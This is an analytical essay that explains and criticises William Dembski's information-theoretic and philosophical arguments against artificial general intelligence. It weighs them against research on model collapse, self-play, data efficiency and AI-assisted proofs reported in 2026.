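# William Dembski's argument that machines cannot match human intelligence

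## Dembski's theory of information and its conservation

William A. Dembski, born in Chicago in 1960, is an American mathematician, philosopher and theologian and a leading theorist of intelligent design. He has also argued since the late 1990s that computers will not match the human mind. His argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a computing machine that matches and then exceeds all human cognitive ability.

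Intelligent design is the claim that an intelligent cause best explains some features of nature, especially living things. Mainstream scientists reject it as a form of creationism. In 2005 a US federal court ruled in *Kitzmiller v. Dover Area School District* that it is not science and stopped a Pennsylvania school district from presenting it in biology classes.

The movement's main institution is the Discovery Institute in Seattle. The biography under Dembski's April 2026 essay, *The Universe Doesn’t Do Charity*, lists him as a founding and senior fellow there. People often call him a former fellow because he resigned in September 2016, but the institute announced his return to the field in February 2021, and the host of Mind Matters' *The Primacy of Information Over Matter* (2024) introduced him as a senior fellow.

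Dembski began writing about AI with "Are We Spiritual Machines?", a 1999 essay in the magazine *First Things* that argued against the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast that machines would overtake human thought. From 2018 he wrote for Mind Matters, the institute's AI news site, including a 2021 series on Erik Larson's book *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*. In 2024 he published the long essay "Artificial General Intelligence as an Idol for Destruction". A monograph on information and several pieces on AI in schools followed in 2025, and "Anti-AI Absolutism" in January 2026. The later texts deal mostly with large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text.

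Dembski's case against AGI rests on a general theory of where information comes from. He developed this theory to argue against Darwinian evolution, and most of the debate over it has been about biology.

### Information, choice and design

Dembski describes information as the narrowing of possibilities. In ID the Future's *Bill Dembski Reveals the Hidden Cost of Information* (2026), the first of four interviews on the Discovery Institute's podcast, he uses his own address as an example. Someone who hears that he is on Earth learns nothing, but hearing that he is in Texas rules out most of the globe, and hearing that he is in the small town of Aubrey rules out most of Texas.

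Probability measures how far the possibilities have been narrowed. The less probable the remaining outcome, the more information it carries, and the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability gives that information in bits. Three heads in a row have a probability of 1/8, so they carry 3 bits. In his April 2026 essay, Dembski uses poker as an example. Of the 2,598,960 possible hands, 1,098,240 contain a single pair, a probability of about 0.42, and only 4 are royal flushes. A single pair therefore carries a little over 1 bit, and a royal flush about 19.

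Improbability alone proves little, since every particular poker hand is as unlikely as every other. Dembski therefore looks for "specified complexity", a pattern that is improbable by chance and also has a short description. The physicist Sean Devine (2014) repeats Dembski's examples in *An Algorithmic Information Theory Challenge to Intelligent Design*. A random set of Scrabble tiles is complex without being specified, the word "the" is specified without being complex, and a Shakespearean sonnet is both. Dembski takes this combination as a reliable sign of design.

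Few specialists accept Dembski's measure. *Information theory, evolutionary computation, and Dembski’s “complex specified information”* (Elsberry and Shallit, 2009) criticizes it in detail, and Devine adds that Dembski sometimes equates rising complexity with more randomness and sometimes with more order. Devine prefers a standard measure, the length of the shortest program that can produce a sequence. For 200 random coin tosses, the program has to list every toss, which takes at least 200 bits. For 200 heads in a row, it needs only the number 200, which takes about 8 bits, and a short instruction to repeat. The difference of roughly 192 bits measures how ordered the second sequence is, and computing it doesn't require guessing about a designer.

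Dembski derives the word "intelligence" from the Latin for "to choose between", and a choice always excludes something. A driver heading from Aubrey to Oklahoma City who takes one turning gives up the others, so each decision produces information in Dembski's sense. He told ID the Future that the whole process of deciding can be handed over to a machine, which is an important concession for AI. He says it is a further question whether a conscious mind with purposes stands behind the decisions. By his own definition, a chess program that picks one move out of thirty is therefore choosing, so his case for keeping machines below people has to rest on another part of the theory.

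### The Easter egg and the price of a hint

Dembski's standard example of what he calls the conservation of information is an Easter egg hunt in a field so large that a blind search has almost no chance. A friend who knows where the egg is tells the searcher through an earpiece to turn right, turn left and walk ten paces straight on, and the searcher finds it. Dembski asks where the instructions came from. Countless other sequences of directions were possible, and nearly all of them miss the egg. Finding a good sequence is therefore also a search, a "search for a search", and he holds that it is no easier than looking for the egg. If the friend read the directions off a map, he argues, somebody had to find the right map, which requires yet another search.

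In a simple game, a prize is hidden in one of 1,024 boxes and a player can open only one. A blind pick succeeds with probability p = 1/1024, so finding the prize is a 10-bit problem. The player could instead use a hint of the form "look in boxes 1 to 4", "look in boxes 5 to 8" and so on. With the correct hint, the player succeeds with probability q = 1/4, which leaves a 2-bit problem, so the hint provides 8 bits. But only one of the 256 hints is correct, so a player who draws one at random gets the correct hint with probability 1/256. Finding the correct hint therefore takes 8 bits, as much information as it provides.

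To prove this in general, suppose a fraction f of the available searches succeed with probability q or better. Those searches alone contribute at least f × q to the average success of the whole collection. If that average is p, the same as for blind search, then f × q cannot be larger than p, so f is at most p/q. Dembski and the engineer Robert J. Marks II, his main collaborator on the subject, developed results of this kind in the 2000s and published a paper on them in an IEEE engineering journal in 2009. They called the original 10 bits endogenous information, the remaining 2 bits exogenous information, and the 8 bits saved active information.

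Dembski's recent presentations use a simpler relation. Let E be the unlikely success and F whatever made it likely. Then

P(E) ≥ P(E|F) × P(F)

where P(E|F) is the probability of E given F. This follows at once from the rule that the total probability of E is its probability by way of F plus its probability without F: drop the second part and the inequality remains. With a fair die, let E be a six and F an even number. P(E) is 1/6, P(E|F) is 1/3 and P(F) is 1/2, and the two sides come out equal. They differ when E can also happen without F. Rain makes the ground wet, but so do sprinklers, so rain is less probable than wet ground. In ID the Future's *Why Intelligence is Necessary to Explain Nature's Functional Information* (2026) Dembski calls this "the most elementary probability theory", and he is right about that.

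Dembski uses this theory against two well-known defences of evolution. In a television debate on monkeys typing Shakespeare, the science educator Eugenie Scott compared natural selection to a technician who stands behind the monkey and whites out every mistake. Dembski answers that such a technician must already know Shakespeare. The biologist Richard Dawkins wrote a program that evolves random letters into the phrase METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL. Blind typing would hit those 28 characters about once in 10^40 tries, but the program succeeds almost every time because it scores each attempt by how many letters match. The same scoring would work for any other phrase of that length. Dembski objects that Dawkins used the scoring rule to explain the phrase but did not explain the rule itself.

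Dembski states the theory most fully in the 2025 monograph *The Law of Conservation of Information: Search Processes Only Redistribute Existing Information*. It replaces the egg hunter with a treasure hunter on a large island, who goes to a mapmaker's offices for the map that shows where the treasure is. In a long passage reprinted in the blog post *Model Collapse without Human Intelligence* (2026), Dembski argues that the hunter's chance of picking a useful map is at most p/q, the bound from the box game. The hunter then tries a company that sells directions to the right filing cabinet, but most of its vast stock of directions is useless. Dembski concludes that the bound applies again at every further level.

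Dembski presents the result as a law about what cannot happen. In his summary, *Nature's Missing Law of Information*, he compares it to the second law of thermodynamics, which patent offices rely on to reject perpetual motion machines. Physicists and biologists have not adopted it as a law. The monograph appeared in *BIO-Complexity*, a small journal with close ties to the intelligent design movement. *Evaluating the 2026 Bio-Complexity papers*, a critic's review on the Peaceful Science forum, lists Dembski's colleagues Winston Ewert and Douglas Axe among this year's authors and describes the principle as "ignored outside ID".

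### Which probabilities go in

The problem with Dembski's argument is the numbers he puts into the algebra, not the algebra itself. The main problem is his premise that the available searches do no better on average than chance.

That premise has a precedent in the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved in the mid-1990s. The theorems state that no search method beats random search when results are averaged over all possible problems. According to LIMSWiki's *Evolutionary informatics*, they concluded that a method can do better only by building in prior knowledge of the problem. But the collection of all possible problems is a strange one, because in almost all of them the quality of one solution has no connection with the quality of its neighbours. Changing a single letter of a genome would be as drastic as replacing all of it. Dembski's 2002 book *No Free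 Lunch* relied on these theorems, and Wolpert dismissed its treatment of them as "written in jello". Dembski has since become more careful and told ID the Future that he does not want to conflate them with his own law. The averaging premise of his search theorem is still open to the same objection as averaging over all possible problems.

In *Biocomplexity article by William Dembski scores 2*, a forum thread opened by Roy, one contributor points out that physical forces weaken quickly with distance, so a reaction in one part of the body hardly affects another, and genes that act on different parts interact little. Small genetic changes therefore tend to have small effects, which lets selection improve genomes gradually. No one has to build this regularity into nature for the benefit of a particular species. By this contributor's account, Dembski replies in the monograph that some physical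 processes are far from smooth. That doesn't refute the contributor, who had claimed only that many are much smoother than random noise, which is enough for selection to work.

The same thread has a smaller case that I find hard to improve on as an illustration of how much the setup decides.

Dembski reports an exhaustive computer search, using a standard word list, for words that evolution could reach from the single letter A, one viable word at a time. The search found no path to HYMN, ENVY, TOFU, OBEY or IDOL. Roy reached IDOL in four steps, through I, ID and IDO, simply by allowing a larger dictionary.

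The inequality also holds only if P means the same thing throughout, so P(E) has to be the probability of E by every route, helped or unhelped. For the WEASEL phrase, Dembski instead uses 1 in 10^40, the chance of typing it blindly, although the phrase turns up far more often than that in a world where people write programs like Dawkins's. This substitution does little harm here, because Dawkins did write the target into his program, but it seriously weakens the argument in biology. To infer that the conditions favouring an eye or an enzyme are extremely improbable, Dembski first needs to know that the eye or enzyme is extremely improbable with all of nature's regularities taken into account, which is what he set out to prove.

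Engineers' uses of evolutionary programs raise a different problem. Dembski opens the monograph by claiming that whatever such programs produce "always needed first to be programmed into them".

On Dembski's account, the programmer had to supply the information beforehand. Roy asks how programmers can smuggle in an answer they do not know. Another contributor to the thread gives the example of the Steiner tree problem, which is to find the shortest network linking a given set of points. Dembski, Marks and Ewert had found code that improved the performance of one program for solving this problem, and they treated that code as hidden information. But the code is the same for every set of points, while the answer is different each time, so the code cannot contain the answer.

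A more charitable contributor suggests that Dembski counts anything that shifts the odds away from uniform randomness as an input of information, whether or not it contains the solution. That reading fits his texts and makes the law much easier to defend. But if the smoothness of physics counts as an input of information, then evolution can use that information, and the question becomes why the laws of physics are as they are.

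Devine objects that Dembski's law, in its older form, is the second law of thermodynamics restated, and that it does not constrain an open system such as the Earth. He also faults Dembski's test for design for eliminating natural explanations before it eliminates chance, when in his view the real choice is between natural law and design. Dembski's 2025 summary contains a reply of sorts to the thermodynamic point. Two compact discs can be alike in their heat and energy while one holds a Beethoven symphony and the other radio noise, so Dembski treats the order of arrangements as separate from thermal order. This distinction is sound and shows that the law is not a copy of the second law, but it does not support the averaging premise.

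Dembski's answer to all of this is that if a smooth landscape makes success likely, we must still ask what made the landscape likely. In a 2022 reply to the mathematician Jason Rosenhouse, he wrote that natural selection "merely siphons from existing sources of information". Most biologists could accept a version of that sentence in which the environment is the source.

### What follows for machines

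Dembski uses the theorem to argue against enthusiasts who expect AI systems to learn from themselves until they become superintelligent. He told ID the Future that conservation of information "actually shows that that can't happen".

The theorem supports a narrower claim, that a search that beats blind chance needs something to improve its odds. AI developers agree, and they spend heavily on supplying it through text, human ratings, test results and measurements. The p/q bound limits the chance of finding a good search by drawing one at random, not how much information a system can take in over time. A machine that runs experiments or reads sensors keeps taking in more.

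The input also doesn't have to come from a mind. The friend with the earpiece knows where the egg is because she saw someone hide it. A camera over the field, connected to a simple program, could give the same directions, and the arithmetic would be identical. The blog post *Model Collapse without Human Intelligence* overlooks this when it extends the law to LLMs. It claims that information cannot grow beyond the human input unless "a conscious agent intervenes", but the inequality has no term for consciousness.

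A machine can also outdo the people who supplied its input. Marks recalls that the cybernetician Ross Ashby asked in 1952 whether a chess machine could outplay its maker, and Marks answers that we now know it can. The earlier writers Dembski cites do not rule this out. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a design for a mechanical computer, had no pretensions to originate anything, and the physicist Léon Brillouin wrote in 1962 that a computer performs "a very valuable transformation of known information". Dembski gives too little weight to the word "valuable". The product of two large primes already determines the primes, so in the strict sense a computer that finds them adds no information, but it still helps anyone who wanted the factors and could not work them out. The rules of chess fit on a page and determine the best moves in every position, yet centuries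 of play did not reveal all of those moves. Dembski's measure of information in bits leaves out the work of computation, which is much of what people want from an intelligent machine.

Dembski needs another argument to get from "input" to "mind". He gives it in ID the Future's *Irreducible Intelligence*, the last of the four interviews, where he allows only three ultimate sources of information: front-loading (it was there from the start), brute chance, and an intelligence that creates it and does not reduce to anything else. He favours the last. But the inequality holds for any events, including those in human heads. If E is a new theorem and F is a mathematician with the right training and the right idea, then F has a probability too, and the information has to be traced back to her teachers, her genes and her luck. Dembski avoids this by exempting purposive agents; once one of them acts,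 he told ID the Future, "you're in a completely different regime". That exemption is a claim about what minds are, and it needs an argument that does not rely on the theorem.

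## Creativity as something machines must receive from outside

Dembski had already made a separate argument in 2024, in "The Oracle Problem", the tenth section of his essay *Artificial General Intelligence as an Idol for Destruction*. That argument relies on the geometry of neural networks and one experimental paper, not on conservation of information. Both arguments conclude that machines only rework what intelligent agents give them, but a flaw in one doesn't affect the other.

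In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary black box that gives an algorithm answers from outside. Alan Turing introduced the idea in his 1938 doctoral thesis. Dembski's example is an oracle for tomorrow's share prices, which would make a trading program very profitable. He extends the term to any outside source of insight, including the muse Homer calls on in the first line of the *Iliad*. For LLMs, he writes, "we are the oracles". He claims that even after training, LLMs cannot thrive unless people keep supplying something new. He explicitly excludes the text they learn from and the people who train them from this role.

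His reasoning has five steps:

1. The networks behind LLMs work in spaces with a finite number of dimensions.
2. Whatever they output is a weighted average of what those spaces already contain, so it drifts toward "a point of mediocrity".
3. Creativity adds new dimensions, at right angles to what exists.
4. A model that learns from its own output therefore decays unless people intervene.
5. AGI would have to learn and grow without people, so AGI is impossible.

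Dembski's conclusion requires machines to be independent of people, but his own definition of AGI does not. A physicist who never saw another measurement or spoke to another physicist would also soon run out of new ideas, and we wouldn't call her unintelligent for that.

### Averages and extrapolation

A convex combination is a weighted average whose weights are never negative and add up to one. Mixing 2 and 4 in equal parts gives 3, and any other mixture also lies between 2 and 4. If networks could only form convex combinations, Dembski would be right that they can't get beyond their starting material.

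Even the simplest fitted model can produce an output that is not a convex combination of its training outputs. The model y = wx has one adjustable number, w. Training it on two examples, input 1 with output 2 and input 2 with output 4, sets w to 2. Given the input 10, the model then returns 20, five times the largest output in its training data. The number 20 is still a combination of 2 and 4 with weights that add up to one, since −8 × 2 + 9 × 4 = 20, but the combination is not convex because one weight is negative.

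Dembski correctly says that everything in a finite-dimensional space is a linear combination of basis vectors, which allows weights of any size and sign. His mistake is to add, without giving a reason, that the combinations are in fact convex. Networks do often extrapolate badly, and 20 is the right answer only if the doubling continues. But a wild guess far outside the data is a different failure from a drift toward the middle.

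The attention step in an LLM does take averages. The network represents each token, a word or piece of a word, as a list of numbers called a vector. For each token, attention takes a weighted average of vectors computed from that token and the ones before it. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) proved in *Attention is not all you need* that in networks made only of attention layers, the vectors rapidly become more alike from layer to layer until they are practically identical. This is close to what Dembski describes.

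They also showed that the other standard parts of the network counteract this. After averaging, an LLM multiplies the result by learned matrices that can stretch or reverse it, then adds the original vector. A feed-forward layer then transforms the sum nonlinearly, for example by setting negative numbers to zero. The final vector can be far from the original average.

Dembski says the spaces are simplexes, the higher-dimensional relatives of triangles. The network's output does lie in one, because the last step assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and these probabilities are never negative and add up to one. But a simplex includes its corners as well as its centre. When a model gives "Paris" nearly all the probability of being the next word, its output is close to a corner, and training pushes the output there whenever the text is predictable.

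The number of dimensions is finite, but this does little to limit novelty, just as a loudspeaker cone can play any symphony while moving back and forth along a single line. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^4,699 different texts of a thousand tokens. Having too few dimensions does limit precision. Yang and colleagues (2018) showed in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* that a network with too few cannot reproduce every pattern of next-word probabilities. This makes some predictions less accurate, but it does not prevent the network from producing whole classes of text.

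Typing monkeys can also produce any text. The important question is whether machines produce good new work far more often than chance would allow, and only experiments can settle it.

### What the collapse experiments found

Dembski's evidence for decay is the abstract of one paper, *The Curse of Recursion* (2023) by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, who published a revised version in *Nature* in 2024. They took a language model with 125 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and trained it further on Wikipedia articles. They then had the model generate a dataset as large as the original and trained the next model on it. They repeated this for several generations. When they kept none of the original text in the training data, perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts real text, rose from about 20 to 28. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture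 produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

Suppose a fact appears in one sentence out of a thousand, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes a thousand sentences to train its successor. The chance that none of them contains the fact is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If that happens, the successor never learns the fact and cannot pass it on. As the process repeats, rare material keeps disappearing and cannot return. This loss comes from training each model on the previous model's output and does not depend on convexity.

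Shumailov and colleagues also ran a version in which they kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation, and the models got only slightly worse. Dembski doesn't mention this. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) added each generation's output to the existing data instead of replacing it. Their exact calculation for a simple linear model showed that the error grows in proportion to the number of generations when data is replaced, but never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the first model's error when data accumulates. Their experiments with models of language, images and molecules showed the same contrast.

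Dembski could reply that the text they kept was written by humans. But he had set the original training data aside, and keeping old text is not the continuing human intervention his argument requires.

Synthetic data can still cause problems. Dohmatob and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Model Collapse*, proved in a simplified setting that even a small fixed share of poor synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, counted eight different definitions of model collapse in the literature and argued that the most alarming forecasts depend on conditions no developer would choose, such as discarding all real data.

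Developers can also check the output before training on it. Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analysed a model that retrains only on its own outputs that an outside verifier has accepted. The model improves at first, but eventually settles at whatever the verifier treats as true. This supports a weak form of the oracle argument, because a biased verifier produces a biased model. But the verifier can be a program. *Model Collapse without Human Intelligence* lists "independent grounding, evaluation, and selection" as the missing ingredients, and a thermometer or a compiler can supply some of these.

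Self-play is the clearest case of improvement without new human input. DeepMind's AlphaZero received the rules of chess, shogi and Go but no human games. It played against itself, starting from random moves, and became stronger than the best existing programs. Dembski discusses AlphaZero earlier in the essay and objects that its method depends on a game that fits neatly into a computer and has a clear measure of good play. This is a fair point about how widely the method applies, but in making it he abandons the general claim that a system learning from its own output fails.

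Zhao and colleagues (2025) brought the method to LLMs in *Absolute Zero*. One model invents short programming puzzles and then tries to solve them, while a code interpreter runs the programs to check the answers. The model gets no reward for inventing puzzles it always or never solves, and the largest reward for those it rarely solves, so the puzzles get harder as it improves. The model had already been trained on human text, but this further training used no human-written problems. On coding and mathematics tests, it did better on average than comparable models trained on tens of thousands of human-selected examples.

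Whether such training creates ability or only brings it out is a harder question. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that trained models solved more problems than the original models when given one attempt at each, but fewer when given hundreds. The training had apparently made good answers more frequent without adding new ones, which is the best experimental support I know of for Dembski's view. But in *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained for longer and on more varied tasks, and found problems that the trained model solved and the original failed on every attempt.

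These methods need a way to tell good results from bad ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, expects them to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Philosophy and fiction offer no such test, so Dembski's worry about mediocrity has more force there than in mathematics.

### Three results from 2026

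Dembski's remaining premise is that real creativity adds a dimension that existing material lacks. Mathematics and cryptography are good places to look for such creativity, because specialists can judge whether a result is new and correct.

In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a proposed US standard for digital signatures designed to resist forgery by quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys in 60 hours, for about $100,000. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the weakness, and its designers withdrew it the next day. People had supplied the cryptographic literature in the training data, the scheme to attack and a collaborator, but nobody had supplied the weakness.

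OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture in October. This 1991 problem concerns how sharply waves can focus, and proving it also settles two other central conjectures of analysis in every dimension. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) presented the proof and a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The conjecture, the mathematics in the training data and Lean all came from people. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a running column on AI and mathematics, notes that OpenAI lists no human authors on such papers, so readers cannot tell from the byline how much its staff steered the work.

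People contributed far more to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how closely the prime numbers follow their expected distribution. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on November 20 that he and Claude had proved it, and released about 17 million lines of Lean code. Yates (2026) reports in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that by the next day the organisations responsible for Lean had confirmed that the code states the hypothesis correctly and proves it without exploiting a loophole in the software.

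Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have done this alone, because an exceptional mathematician guided it for months. Quanta Magazine agrees that the proof seems to have needed Alpöge's expertise. Of the three results, only this one still supports a claim about the limits of machine ability, and that claim is weaker than Dembski's. In Dembski's account, the human oracle provides the new idea and the machine recombines it. Alpöge describes a more mixed collaboration. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the finish.

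Other results needed much less guidance. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) contrasts Alpöge's months of work with the 377 results OpenAI released in early October, most of which came from a single prompt. In August, Claude had found a partial result about the Riemann hypothesis, which Anthropic describes as an unintended byproduct of asking it to attack the hypothesis itself. Claude then recommended that a human number theorist check the work.

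The Riemann proof also bears on the idea of new dimensions. According to Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the mathematician Terence Tao said in March 2026 that such a problem would probably need a new type of mathematics, or a connection between areas nobody had connected before. As far as mathematicians can yet tell, the proof needed no new type of mathematics. Zador, who is not a mathematician, used Claude to sort the steps of five computer-checked proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof was spread over about 12 fields, more than any of the others, and 29% of its links joined steps in different fields. The sorting relied on file names and is rough, but it suggests that a proof can settle one of the greatest open problems by combining existing mathematics on a scale that no person had managed.

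Dembski could answer that he only ever allowed machines to combine existing material. In Mind Matters' *Anti-AI Absolutism* (2026), he grants that LLMs can offer "genuine insights", typically by picking up some signal in their training data. This is hard to reconcile with the 2024 claim that they "can't output anything fundamentally new", unless he means that an insight drawn from existing material is never fundamentally new. But every theorem follows from axioms that mathematicians have already written down, so if that makes a machine's proof unoriginal, it makes every human proof unoriginal too.

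Using a proof checker doesn't show that machines must receive creativity from outside either. *Model Collapse without Human Intelligence* argues that an LLM relying on a system like Lean inherits the intelligence of the people who built that system. The LLM does inherit their logic, but Lean contains no proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and a verdict of "valid" or "not valid" alone carries at most one bit of information.

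So the claim that survives is mostly about where information came from. In these cases people chose the goal, and people wrote the mathematics that the models learned, but relying on earlier mathematicians is compatible with any level of ability. The Fields medallist Tim Gowers, quoted in Quanta Magazine, rightly distinguishes that reliance from credit for the solution. Discussing an earlier OpenAI result, the disproof of a conjecture in geometry, he observed that the model had used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", but added that no human had received credit for the solution itself, and that none should.

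### Where human ideas come from

Dembski accepts that if creativity has to come from outside, people need an outside source too, and he says they have one. His main evidence is the experience of the French mathematician Henri Poincaré, who spent fifteen days trying to prove that a certain kind of function could not exist. One evening he drank black coffee and lay awake while ideas "collided until pairs interlocked", and by morning he had shown that such functions do exist. Later he left on a geological excursion and forgot about the work. As he stepped onto an omnibus at Coutances, he suddenly saw that the transformations he had used to define the functions were identical with those of non-Euclidean geometry. He felt certain at once, and checked the result when he got home.

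For Dembski, such moments suggest that people receive ideas as a radio receives a symphony it did not compose. He argues that physics allows this, because earlier events do not fully determine quantum events, and nothing in quantum theory excludes "the input of information from transcendent sources".

In the 1908 lecture that contains the story, Poincaré instead attributed such flashes to unconscious work that continues after conscious effort has stopped. He thought the mind forms many combinations of ideas, and a sense of mathematical beauty lets the promising ones reach consciousness. He added that the most fertile combinations often join elements from distant fields, as his insight on the omnibus did. He could have been wrong about how his own mind worked, but the feeling that an idea came from elsewhere isn't reliable evidence either, because it is equally consistent with unconscious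 computation and with an outside source.

A recent case involving a machine resembles the story of Poincaré's omnibus. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Alpöge used Claude to disprove the Jacobian conjecture on the day of the football World Cup final in July 2026. Another mathematician had suggested the problem, and Alpöge later thanked the model for working during the match.

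Another weakness of the appeal to quantum physics is that it applies to machines too. LLMs normally choose each token partly at random, according to the probabilities they have computed. Engineers can take the random numbers for this from a device that measures quantum noise, which makes the choice of each token as open to outside influence as any event in a brain. Turing saw this possibility in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). While discussing telepathy, which he took more seriously than most scientists do now, he remarked that a questioner's mind might influence a computer's random number generator and so improve its answers.

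In the same paper, Turing responded to Lovelace's remark that Babbage's engine could not originate anything. He said that machines often surprised him, and asked how anyone could be sure that a person's original work did not grow from a seed planted by teaching or come from following well-known general principles. He suspected that people who dismiss the surprise assume that a mind that knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences. But mathematicians knew the definition of the HAWK scheme for years without knowing that it was weak.

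Turing also considered a religious objection, that thinking is a function of the immortal soul, which God has given to people but not to machines. He answered that this limits God's power, since an omnipotent God could give a soul to an elephant or a machine. Dembski similarly needs a reason why the broadcast in his radio analogy reaches brains but not circuits. He comes closest to giving one in a passage on immortality, where he states that humans alone among physical creatures are made in the image of God. This part of his argument depends on a religious doctrine, although he says early on that his essay "is not a religious essay".

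## Learning, generality and understanding in people and machines

Dembski also makes arguments about how much people and machines need in order to learn, how many kinds of task each can take on, and whether a machine can understand anything. These arguments do not depend on where information or ideas come from. He made most of them between 2021 and 2024, and newer systems have since tested several.

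### Learning from less

The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too little speech to work out a language from it, so part of the ability must be inborn. He called this "the poverty of the stimulus". Dembski says his argument works whether or not Chomsky is right about inborn ability, because machines need so much more input than people. A child who heard 200 words a minute, day and night, for ten years would hear about a billion words. GPT-4, the leading model when Dembski wrote, learned from at least hundreds of billions. He adds that Tesla processes 160 billion video frames a day from its cars to develop self-driving software.

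The gap is real, and for language it is wider than Dembski's figures suggest, because children sleep and adults don't talk to them constantly. For driving, he leaves out what the learner already knows. A 17-year-old who has been awake 16 hours a day has seen the equivalent of about 11 billion frames, at 30 frames a second, before the first driving lesson. Tesla still collects more frames than that in two hours.

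In Mind Matters' *Bill Dembski* (2025), a podcast interview, Dembski concludes that human intelligence is on "a fundamentally different scale of being". His own theory, conservation of information, suggests a simpler explanation. If two people find the same Easter egg and one needed far fewer directions, the theory implies that she knew more at the start. Chomsky proposed that children have such a head start, which a neural network that begins as random numbers lacks. Dembski also understates what children need. He writes that a child can learn language even if neglected, deaf or blind, but deaf children who aren't exposed to sign language in their early years often never become fluent in any language.

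Researchers have tried to find out how much of the gap comes from how companies train their models. BabyLM is a yearly contest to train a language model on at most 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear by the early teens. In *Bigger Is Not Always Better*, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) reported that, on the first contest's tests of grammar and language use, the winners beat models trained on trillions of words. They concluded that a model can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-sized dataset, though not yet in a way that is plausible for a child. The winners had gone over the same text hundreds of times, and in 2025 the organisers limited entrants to ten passes.

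So a network can learn grammar from far less text than GPT-4 received. Neither a network nor a child can learn chemistry, law and the history of France from 100 million words of children's books and conversation.

Models can also learn from small amounts of material after training. In *Gemini 1.5*, Google's Gemini Team (2024) gave its model a grammar book, a word list and some example sentences for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. The model translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock and colleagues (2025) found that most of the benefit in such experiments came from the example sentences, not the grammatical explanations. Children also learn their first language mainly from examples.

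Machines still learn less efficiently than people, but needing more practice doesn't limit the skill they can reach. AlphaZero needed millions of practice games, far more than a grandmaster plays in a lifetime, but it became the stronger player. Slow learning matters most where examples are scarce or expensive, as they are for a robot starting an unfamiliar job.

### General ability and the best explanation

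In 1637 René Descartes wrote that reason is "a universal instrument", while a machine needs a specific arrangement of parts for every specific action. Dembski thinks this still describes AI. A chess program doesn't play the video game Minecraft. Engineers could bundle a chess program with a Minecraft program, but this "kludge" wouldn't show them how to build something that can learn any game. He adds that nobody expects Tesla's driving images to help pilot a helicopter. He counts even the use of language as another specific domain.

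Dembski is right about the kludge. But six months before his essay appeared, *RT-2* (Brohan et al., 2023) showed that training in one domain can help in another. Brohan and colleagues took a model trained on text and images from the web and trained it further on recordings of a robot arm, with the arm's movements written as tokens. When they asked for an object that could serve as a hammer, the robot picked up a rock, though nobody had demonstrated this to it. The model had learned about rocks and hammers from the web and about moving the arm from the recordings, and it combined the two in a single network.

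By late 2026, single models can handle a much wider range of tasks. AFP's *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) reports that an engineer used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, found that the same model broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, though the network had no defenders and the model had some extra starting access. Calling all of this one domain, "language", stretches the word to cover most desk work.

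Dembski's argument holds up better for physical work. He wrote that a robot would take us "a long way toward AGI" if it could hold a conversation, drive safely, learn new board games, play instruments, sculpt, and do plumbing and electrical work. No robot comes close to doing all of this. AI's performance on desk work is also uneven. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

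Dembski made a more specific claim about generality in *Why Computers Will Likely Never Perform Abductive Inferences* (Mind Matters, 2021). Abductive inference means reasoning from evidence to its best explanation. Suppose documents vanish from a safe deposit box. A corrupt bank official may have taken them, or a relative, or the owner, who has since lost her memory. Space aliens or the local zookeeper would also fit the facts. More evidence eliminates some explanations but suggests new ones, so the list never ends. People somehow see at once that they should investigate the official rather than the zookeeper, but Dembski, following Erik Larson, wrote that "we have no clue how to program relevance".

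He supports this with the Löwenheim-Skolem theorem, a result in logic which he takes to show that any consistent set of statements has infinitely many models. But a model in logic is just a structure in which the statements are true, and it doesn't have to explain why they are true. The theorem also holds no matter who is reasoning, so if it ruled out abduction by computers, it would rule out abduction by people too.

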